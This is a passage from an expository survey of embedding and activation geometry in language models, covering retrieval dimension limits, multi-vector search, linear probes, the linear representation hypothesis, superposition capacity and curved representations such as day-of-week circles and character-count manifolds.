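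This scheme is unusable on a large collection because the vectors for large t are almost identical after scaling to length 1. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰ for pairs from 50,000 documents, far below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers.

With unlimited dimensions, the best margin γ for all sets of k is about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to reach a margin of this size grows in proportion to k·log(n/k). Going from a million documents to a trillion therefore only about doubles the number of dimensions needed.

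The proof starts from the best vectors in unlimited dimensions and projects the documents onto a smaller number of random directions. A set of documents has a query with margin γ exactly when, after the vectors of all the unwanted documents are reversed, no weighted average of the document vectors is shorter than γ. Random projection roughly preserves the lengths of these averages, so suitable queries also exist in the smaller space. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't give an exact number of dimensions for a particular collection.

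The figure of 12 dimensions for 46 documents also depends on the training method. Weller and colleagues used a contrastive loss, but Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss, which judges each query-document pair separately, succeeded in far fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the document vectors and used the average of the wanted documents' vectors as the query. The number of dimensions they needed grew only logarithmically with the number of documents, even though this setup has less freedom than the original experiment. This suggests that the optimisation limited the original experiment more than the vector space did.

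It is also debatable whether anyone needs every possible set. The search benchmark QUEST has 3,357 queries, each with 20 right answers among 325,000 documents, but those documents could form about 10⁹² different sets of 20. Weller and colleagues reply that users can join any topics with "or", as in QUEST's "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and that search instructions are getting more complicated. This is a fair reason to expect searches for more unusual combinations, but they would still cover only a tiny fraction of all sets.

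### Why trained models fall short

If the embeddings have enough dimensions, training must be failing to use them. One possible reason is that LIMIT's long lists of unrelated likes don't resemble the text that embedding models learn from. Weller and colleagues tested this by training a model on similar queries about other items. The trained model put at most 2.8% of the right answers in the top ten, so they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem.

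Archish S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model on some of LIMIT's queries, and its top-ten score on the remaining queries rose from 1% to 40%. But much of this gain may come from a shortcut. The right answers to all the queries are among the same 46 people, so a model that ranks those 46 first, in random order, will score 22% in the top ten and 100% in the top 50. The trained model also scored 100% in the top 50. A model trained on queries that name two items gave more convincing results. It ranked 28% of the right answers in the top two, while a random order of the 46 would put 4% there.

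Training on LIMIT also damaged the model's other abilities. Its top-100 score on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, fell from 63% to 38%. Easily confused terms such as "iced tea" and "black tea" explain little of the original failure. When distinct single-token nouns replaced them, the top-ten score of the model without LIMIT training rose only from 1% to 3%.

Noise is another obstacle, especially in large collections. Suppose a model gives each item a random direction rather than its own coordinate. A list's score for an item that isn't on it is then typically about 1/√d in size, instead of 0. In 64 dimensions that is 0.125, close to a real match's 0.14, so thousands of the 50,000 people would outrank a correct answer. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016. Researchers call this effect "drowning in documents", and it also occurs outside LIMIT. When Archish S and colleagues added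 a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the top-ten score of single-vector search fell by roughly 20%.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested document vectors separately from the models that encode queries. They froze the document vectors and used the known answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right answers, even with 768-dimensional document vectors from DistilBERT, a small model. Query vectors from trained models rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model retrieved 98% of the answers to its training queries but only about 25% for new ones.

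However, calculated vectors can succeed easily. If a query has only one right answer, the query can be given that document's own vector, which will retrieve the document wherever it lies. The experiment is good evidence that there are enough dimensions, but the documents may still be arranged in a way that no model could learn to search.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning can be hard even when a good arrangement exists. In their artificial task, a query is a choice of keywords from P possible ones, and each document has a code of zeros and ones. Each digit of the correct code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from a hidden list. A small neural network can compute this, but changing one keyword can change many digits, so similar queries have unrelated answers. To do better than guessing, a learner that sees only averages over the training data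 needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with P. Gradient descent is restricted in this way under certain conditions on precision and batch size. However, a learner that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly with linear algebra, and few real searches depend on whether a count is odd or even.

Extra dimensions help ordinary models to some extent. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models at embedding sizes from 32 to 28,672. Results kept improving with size on searches like those in the training data, though by less and less, and got worse on some other tasks.

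### Several vectors per text

A search engine can also keep several vectors per text, usually one per token. The model ColBERT introduced this approach in 2020, with a comparison called MaxSim, or Chamfer similarity. For each query vector, it finds the highest dot product with any of the document's vectors, then averages the results:

score(Q, X) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q max_x (q·x)

Here q runs over the query's vectors, x over the document's, and |Q| is the number of query vectors. If the 48 items a person likes have perpendicular vectors of length 1, a query vector for "quokkas" scores 1 against the matching item. Merging the 48 vectors into one reduces that score to 0.14, because the merged vector also represents the other 47 items.

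Wikum and colleagues trained GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, on 70% of the LIMIT queries, and it found 99.8% of the right answers to the rest. A single-vector Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right answers to the rest. Archish S and colleagues saw little damage to the multi-vector model's other abilities. Its top-100 score on MS MARCO fell from 83% to 82%.

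The comparison isn't equal in storage. At 128 numbers per token, a text of 100 tokens takes 12,800 numbers, three times as many as a 4,096-number embedding. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proves that the advantage is more than a matter of storage. For some collections with up to m vectors per document, single vectors can reproduce all the scores to within an error ε only if their dimension is at least

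(ε²m)^(c/ε)

for some constant c. Each document in these collections needs at most 2m² numbers. When ε is small enough and m large enough, a single vector must be longer than the document's whole set of vectors put together.

The proof arranges the scores in a table, with a row for each query and a column for each document. Single vectors of dimension D can only produce tables of rank D or less, in which every row is a combination of the same D basic rows. Jayaram builds documents whose table encodes NAND, a logical function that is false only when all its inputs are true. Only a high-degree polynomial can approximate NAND, and an existing theorem converts that degree into a minimum rank. However, the bound applies to reproducing the scores, and a search engine needs only their order, which may require fewer dimensions.

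A MaxSim score is also easier to explain than a single dot product, because it is an average of similarity scores, each between one query token and one document token. But the token vectors are no easier to interpret than other vectors.

### Capacity and readable content

The number of sets a dot product can pick out doesn't determine how much information a vector can hold. There are about 2³¹⁷ ways to choose 48 items from 1,850, so ten 32-bit numbers, which have 320 bits, could encode a person's whole list. A program with the codebook could recover the list exactly, even if distances between the vectors were useless for search.

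Vectors can also support perfect search without containing anything meaningful. In the polynomial scheme, every pair of documents has a query that retrieves it, yet each document's vector records only its serial number. The scheme with 1,850 coordinates also answers every LIMIT query, but a person can read each of its coordinates.

High capacity also makes vectors easier to misread. Much like a search query, a linear probe uses a direction and a cut-off to separate texts that have a property from texts that don't. In d dimensions, a probe can split d + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, it could perfectly fit random labels on 4,097 texts, so only its accuracy on new texts is evidence that the vectors represent the property.

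## Which concepts can be read from a vector as directions?

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept became popular through word analogies. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that the word embeddings of a neural language model had regular differences. Subtracting "man" from "king" gave nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "queen", which people usually write as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

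GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reportedly got 75% of the answers right on early tests of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". On a later, larger test called BATS, it got less than 30%, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

The usual scoring also inflated the results, because it removes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "king" is (5, 0), "queen" is (4, 2), "man" is (1, 2) and "woman" is (1, 2.5). Then king − man + woman is (5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with "king" and only 0.93 with "queen". The method gets the answer right only because "king" is excluded, so the test partly measures whether "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king".

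Comparing the differences between paired words' vectors directly avoids the problem. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) did this with the unembedding vectors of Meta's Llama 2 for 27 concepts, such as male–female, singular–plural and English–French. They left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences of the other pairs to get a direction, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed in that direction. For every concept except thing–part, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did.

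### How a linear probe works

Word pairs only work for concepts that a change of one word can express. For others, such as whether a statement is true, researchers use a linear probe:

1. Collect texts with known labels, for example true statements (1) and false ones (0).
2. Run the model on each text and save an activation x, always from the same layer and position.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels. The prediction is usually a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).
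4. Measure the accuracy on new texts, preferably about other topics.

For example, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation x = (1, 0.5) gives w·x + b = 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of "true". The weights w define a direction, and the probability depends only on how far x lies along it.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe distinguished true from false statements across many topics and datasets. Other researchers have used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews, the political leaning of a text, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books.

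### What a probe can't show

High accuracy shows that the activation contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information or that w represents the concept the researcher had in mind.

Testing a probe on new texts can show that it has memorised its training set, but not that it has learned to recognise individual words. Researchers can check for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and training a second probe to predict these labels. If a probe for parts of speech scores 90% and the probe for random labels scores 85%, most of the first probe's success may come from recognising words.

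A probe should also be compared with a simple baseline. If a classifier that only counts words does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed the property. Correlations between properties are harder to catch. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness as well. A direction computed from word pairs such as "king" and "roi" avoids this because both words refer to men.

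Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing an activation x along it while the model runs. They either add a multiple of the direction's unit vector u to x (steering) or remove the direction by replacing x with x − (x·u)u. If the output changes as predicted and unrelated properties stay the same, the direction has a causal role. Large changes can give x values it would not normally take, so effects from small changes are more convincing.

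Low accuracy from a linear probe is also inconclusive. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes could tell black discs from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, and accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and on whose turn it is. If both are coded as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which a linear probe can't compute because it can only take a weighted sum.

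### One name for several hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Its usual statement is that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase, up from 11 in 2023, and many of the papers simply assumed it in order to justify a method. It covers at least three claims about a concept:

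- A direction can read it: some w and b exist for which w·x + b predicts the concept.
- A direction can change it: adding some vector v to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves independent concepts alone.
- It is a direction: changing only that concept always moves the vector the same way, as from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".

People also disagree about how many features the hypothesis covers. The strong version covers all of them and is false, since some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction. The weak version covers only some features, so no counterexample could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts for every claim, and whether it is about the information being present or the model using it, so that the claim can be refuted. For example, Merullo and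 colleagues found linear maps from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their CEOs, and traced the difference to how often the two names occur together in the training data.

Next-token training gives one reason to expect concepts to be directions. If x is the final activation and γ(token) is a token's unembedding vector, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" is x·(γ(king) − γ(queen)). If these odds equalled the odds of "man" against "woman" in every context, γ(king) − γ(queen) and γ(man) − γ(woman) would have the same dot product with every activation. If activations also vary in all directions, the two differences must be the same vector.

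Real odds are less regular, since "Long live the" favours "king" over "queen" much more than it favours "man" over "woman". But *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can still make the differences for one concept parallel. The proof uses a simplified loss, keeps the activations fixed and covers only the final layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

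### Why the ordinary angle has no special status

None of the three claims mentions angles, but researchers routinely compare directions by cosine. Next-token training doesn't determine these cosines, and the freedom goes beyond the stretched axes of the film recommender described earlier. Multiply every unembedding vector by any invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of its transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Every score stays the same:

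(A⁻ᵀx)·(Aγ) = xᵀA⁻¹Aγ = x·γ

Adding one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors doesn't change the model's probabilities either. It adds the same amount to every token's score, and the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

For example, suppose the male–female direction is (1, 0) and the English–French direction is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart. Let A subtract the second coordinate from the first. The matching change to activations adds the first coordinate to the second:

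| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male–female | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English–French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between them | 45° | 90° |
| An activation | (2, 3) | (2, 5) |
| Its dot products with the two | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |

Parallel differences between vectors stay parallel under any linear transformation A, so a concept can still be a direction even though A can change the angles between directions. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

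Ordinary angles still often work reasonably well in practice. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular, so training may produce certain angles even though the loss doesn't favour them.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch propose replacing the dot product with a causal inner product, which is any inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. The change from English to French is not separable from the change from English to Russian, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

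To find one, they assume that one concept's value for a random vocabulary word reveals nothing about a separable concept. A random French word, for example, is no more likely to be male than a random English one. This leads them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The result is the same as an ordinary dot product after whitening, which stretches the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. The formula also removes the ambiguity from the choice of A. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by A turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

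(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

However, other formulas also satisfy the rule about meaning, because it leaves one number per dimension free. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of these numbers to 1 without a principle for doing so.

Multiplying a word-pair direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also gives a steering vector. Llama 2 normally continues "Long live the" with "king". As Park, Choe and Veitch added more of the male–female vector to the final activation, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" fell out of the top five. In a similar test, the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, as expected if capitalisation is separable from gender.

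This is limited evidence of a causal role. If two tokens have unembedding vectors γ₁ and γ₂, adding v to the final activation changes their log-odds by v·(γ₁ − γ₂), whatever the text. No later layer processes the change, so the experiment tests how the unembedding vectors are arranged, not how the model computes with the concept.

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Word pairs again aligned better than random ones, although the effect was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Adding the vectors shifted token scores but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

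### Which changes should a claim ignore?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) extend the argument about angles to every version of the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a claim about a representation has to specify a "group action", meaning the set of transformations of the vector space that count as changing only how the representation is described.

A change of coordinates can change the angle between a probe and a steering vector without changing the model or the probe's readings. If a matrix B transforms all activations, the difference v between two activations, such as a steering vector, becomes Bv, but a probe w has to become B⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. In the example above, B adds the first coordinate to the second, so a steering vector of (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), while a probe of (1, 0) stays the same. The two vectors were identical and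 are now 45 degrees apart.

Different measurements survive different transformations:

| Measurement | Transformations that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Whether directions lie in one line or plane | Any invertible matrix |
| Cosine between two directions | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Length of a steering vector | Rotation only |

A study can also confuse a vector with its direction. Arditi and colleagues calculated a vector that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They added the vector at its full length in one experiment and removed its direction in another, and treated both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but point out that only the first depends on the vector's length.

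Whether the cosine between two vectors is meaningful also depends on where in the model they are read. Ordinary attention compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors by dot product. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the attention unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine doesn't reflect what the model computes. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, rotations also leave the computation unchanged, but they preserve cosines, so this objection is much weaker there.

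Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a single trained model are facts about that model, but they say researchers must show that the angles recur in other training runs before generalising.

### Animals, mammals and nonsense words

The male–female direction has two natural ends, but "animal" has no obvious opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. In the whitened space, a perfect "animal" vector has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of 0 with every other word. If its dot product with "dog" were higher than with "parrot", using the vector to make animal words more likely would also favour "dog" over "parrot", so the vector would mix two concepts.

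They prove that a parent concept must then be perpendicular to whatever distinguishes its children. For example, if animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1), then both mammal − animal and bird − mammal are perpendicular to animal. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal part. The members of a category form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

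The main test used Google's Gemma-2B and 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the remaining 30% also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the categories correspond to directions.

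The steering results were less clear. Adding the plant–animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs often changed.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on word sets that shouldn't have this geometry. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" came out almost perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated words, also gave perpendicular vectors and simplices. Animal categories gave the same result even when the unembedding matrix contained random numbers.

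Whitening explains much of this. Golechha and colleagues imagine a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose a, b and c are "bleggs", and only a is a "lant". If the token vectors have length 1, the vector that fits Park's definition of blegg is (a + b + c)/3, and the vector for lant is a. Blegg's dot products with lant and with itself are both 1/3, so blegg is exactly perpendicular to lant − blegg, even though the categories are meaningless. Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

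The published version of Park's paper includes two controls to address this objection. The first replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the difference between child and parent is then far from perpendicular to the parent. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast with the real parents trivial, because if a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is automatically −0.71.

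The second control is better. The vectors can be perpendicular simply because every word in "mammal" is also in "animal", so Park and colleagues fitted each vector to its own random 70% of the words. Child-minus-parent vectors, such as mammal minus animal, stayed nearly perpendicular to their parents in the real model, but after shuffling the cosine was about −0.2. Mammal words therefore score about as high on the animal direction as animal words in general. Still, near-perpendicular vectors or a neat simplex can't establish by themselves that a model has a concept.

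The result for joy and sadness is understandable, because "She was overcome with" makes both kinds of word more likely. But the result means that subtracting the sadness vector won't add joy, so steering from one emotion to the other requires the difference between their vectors.

Pairs of directions that are not perpendicular may be more informative than pairs that are. Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening could make most of their language directions nearly perpendicular, so they looked at the exceptions, which matched known relationships between languages.

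Hierarchies also don't require a special mechanism inside the model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar arrangement from how often words appear near each other, and finds it in both word2vec, an older kind of word embedding, and large language models. The directions with the most variance separate broad categories, and those with less variance separate finer ones.

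Park's method covers only single tokens at the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers multi-token names by learning a linear map from the activation of a child concept, such as "Babe Ruth", at one layer to the activation of its parent, "baseball player", at a later layer.

### How many features can a vector store as directions?

Superposition lets a vector store more features than it has dimensions, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculate how many. They separate two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ:

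x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe bᵢ whose reading bᵢ·x is within ε of zᵢ. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows like k·log(m/k), a classical result. With linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that it grows at most like k²·log m and at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Reading features by directions is therefore a stronger requirement, and the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

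The upper limit comes from using the same random vector of length 1 as both aᵢ and bᵢ. The reading of feature i is then

aᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum is the interference from other active features. If every dot product between different vectors is below ε/k, the interference is below ε. Random vectors achieve this with about 4k²·ln(m)/ε² dimensions. For a million features with four active at once and ε = 0.5, that is about 3,500 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of features to a trillion, but raising k from four to ten takes about 22,000 dimensions.

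These figures guarantee accuracy even for the worst combination of features, but interference usually cancels in part. With 100 features active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. Even so, roughly 1,400 of a million features would be off by more than 0.5.

To derive the lower limit, Garg and colleagues consider the table of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its values must be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but with d dimensions its rank is at most d, and a table whose rank is too low can't come that close to the identity matrix. Every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. They then use a counting argument to show that one probe gets interference from so many features that k of them together shift its reading in the same direction by more than ε. Adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to the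 probes doesn't help much.

Probes can recover two features perfectly even if the feature vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes are (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy". A text about a happy cat has the activation (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and both probes give 1.

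Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which all the feature vectors point almost the same way and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's vector, yet every reading is accurate. This requires long vectors. If all feature vectors and probes have length 1 and the errors are tiny, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's vector, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Without a limit on length, a high cosine between two feature vectors doesn't show that the concepts are related or that a probe would confuse them.

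## Are some concepts stored as curved shapes?

A single direction can put the days of the week in order, but it can't represent them as a cycle. If Monday to Sunday have the values 0 to 6 along a line, Sunday and Monday are farther apart than any other two days. A second dimension lets the days go around a circle:

day n → (cos(360°·n/7), sin(360°·n/7))

Each day is then about 51 degrees from the next, including Sunday from Monday, and adding days becomes a rotation. Saturday (n = 5) is at (−0.22, −0.97). Adding four days rotates that point by 4 × 51.43 ≈ 205.7 degrees to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday (n = 2). The calculation needs no extra step for passing the end of the week. A rotation is a multiplication by a matrix, which transformers do all the time.

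Linear probes can read both coordinates of the circle, so the circle still fits a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis. But neither coordinate is a concept by itself. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

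### Days, months and numbers

Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months are arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use such circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right despite having the circle, so the circle alone isn't enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

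A model can also use the circle without adding by rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model does ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert the 14 to February. To test this, they copied part of an activation from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the copying. Copying from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14 or, oddly, 114.

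The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25. The two studies are compatible if the model reads the starting month from the circle and does the addition in a different format.

That format also uses circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, write it as

x → cos and sin of 360°·x/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with x/100

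The circle with T = 10 represents a number's last digit. On it, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 504 degrees, the same position as 144 degrees, which represents 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14. A circle combined with a straight coordinate makes a helix, so researchers usually call this representation the number helix.

Hong and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a model for arranging numbers in a helix. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, rose from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order made accuracy worse, so the gain came from the geometry, not from the extra loss term. Imposing the helix on a model that hadn't been trained with it didn't help, presumably because the other layers hadn't learned to use it.

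### Counting the characters in a line

The most complete account of a curved representation concerns line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. It needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word, but its input is only a series of token numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", is too long, so the model starts a new line.

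The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for every count from 1 to 150. The averages form a manifold, in this case a one-dimensional curve, that twists through about six dimensions. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but this doesn't show that the curve is straight, because a linear probe can also track position along a helix, which keeps advancing along its axis. The team began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress.

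The curve bends because of a trade-off between dimensions and precision. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along one direction would take only one dimension, but the vector for 150 would have to be extremely long, because neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 must differ by more than the noise. Normalisation would then remove most of the differences in length. A curve that ripples through a few extra dimensions is longer than a simple arc, so it leaves more room between neighbours.

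A small example shows the cost. Compare an ordinary circle with this closed curve in four dimensions:

θ → (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2

| Separation of two points | Cosine on the circle | Cosine on the rippled curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 105° | −0.26 | −0.56 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

Neighbours are easier to tell apart on the rippled curve, but similarity no longer falls steadily with separation. Points on opposite sides are more alike than points 105 degrees apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, among Haiku's count vectors. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. Cosine similarity can therefore show that two counts are close, but it does not reliably show how far apart distant counts are.

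To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, have matrices that line up the two curves with a small offset. The cosine between a count and a width is at most about 0.25 before a head applies these matrices, but rises close to 1 afterwards when the count is slightly below the width.

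Suppose, as a simplification, that the vectors for the character count and the line width each move 2 degrees around a circle per character. With 45 characters on a line of 50, the count is at 90 degrees and the width at 100. An attention head that rotates counts by 10 degrees gets its highest dot product when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the counts and widths lay along a straight line, the dot product would be count times width, which rises with each character and so has no peak to mark the edge.

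One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets. In later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, a score based on this boundary was higher for a place with a line break than for one without 91% of the time.

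Several interventions support this account:

- Removing the count's subspace greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere.
- In the "aluminum" example, the team subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for another count. Making this change in only six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.
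- Some counting heads also attend to the string @@, which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the example, with the line length unchanged, disrupted the prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the team tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly code or delimiters.

This is much stronger evidence than a plot of a curve, since the team predicted an error from the mechanism and then produced it. But character counts are easy to study, because a researcher can calculate the right value for every token. The team does not explain how the model works out the line width from several earlier lines of different lengths.

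### Cosine as a measure of distance along a curve

Ringing affects long distances, but short ones may be enough. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues on a colour wheel. They make two assumptions:

1. Each value has its own vector of length 1, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
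2. For two values a short distance d apart, the cosine of their vectors depends only on d and falls as d grows: cos = g(d²), with a negative slope g′(0).

The squared distance between the vectors, 2 − 2cos, is about −2g′(0)·d² for a small step. Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

length of a path along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the matching path through the values

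So the shortest path along the curve corresponds to the shortest path between the values. On the rippled curve above, the length of the path is √2.5 (about 1.58) times the separation in radians. Going halfway around is always twice as far as going a quarter of the way, even though the cosine on this curve is higher at 180 degrees (0) than at 90 (−0.5).

Modell and colleagues tested this on an OpenAI text embedding model, using colours and the dates of the year, and on GPT-2 activations for the years 1900 to 1999. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest route through the links as the distance along the curve. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. The results for colours gave only weak support.

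The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but equal intervals of time didn't cover equal lengths of it. Modell and colleagues then measured time as log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but this scale was chosen after the first one failed, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

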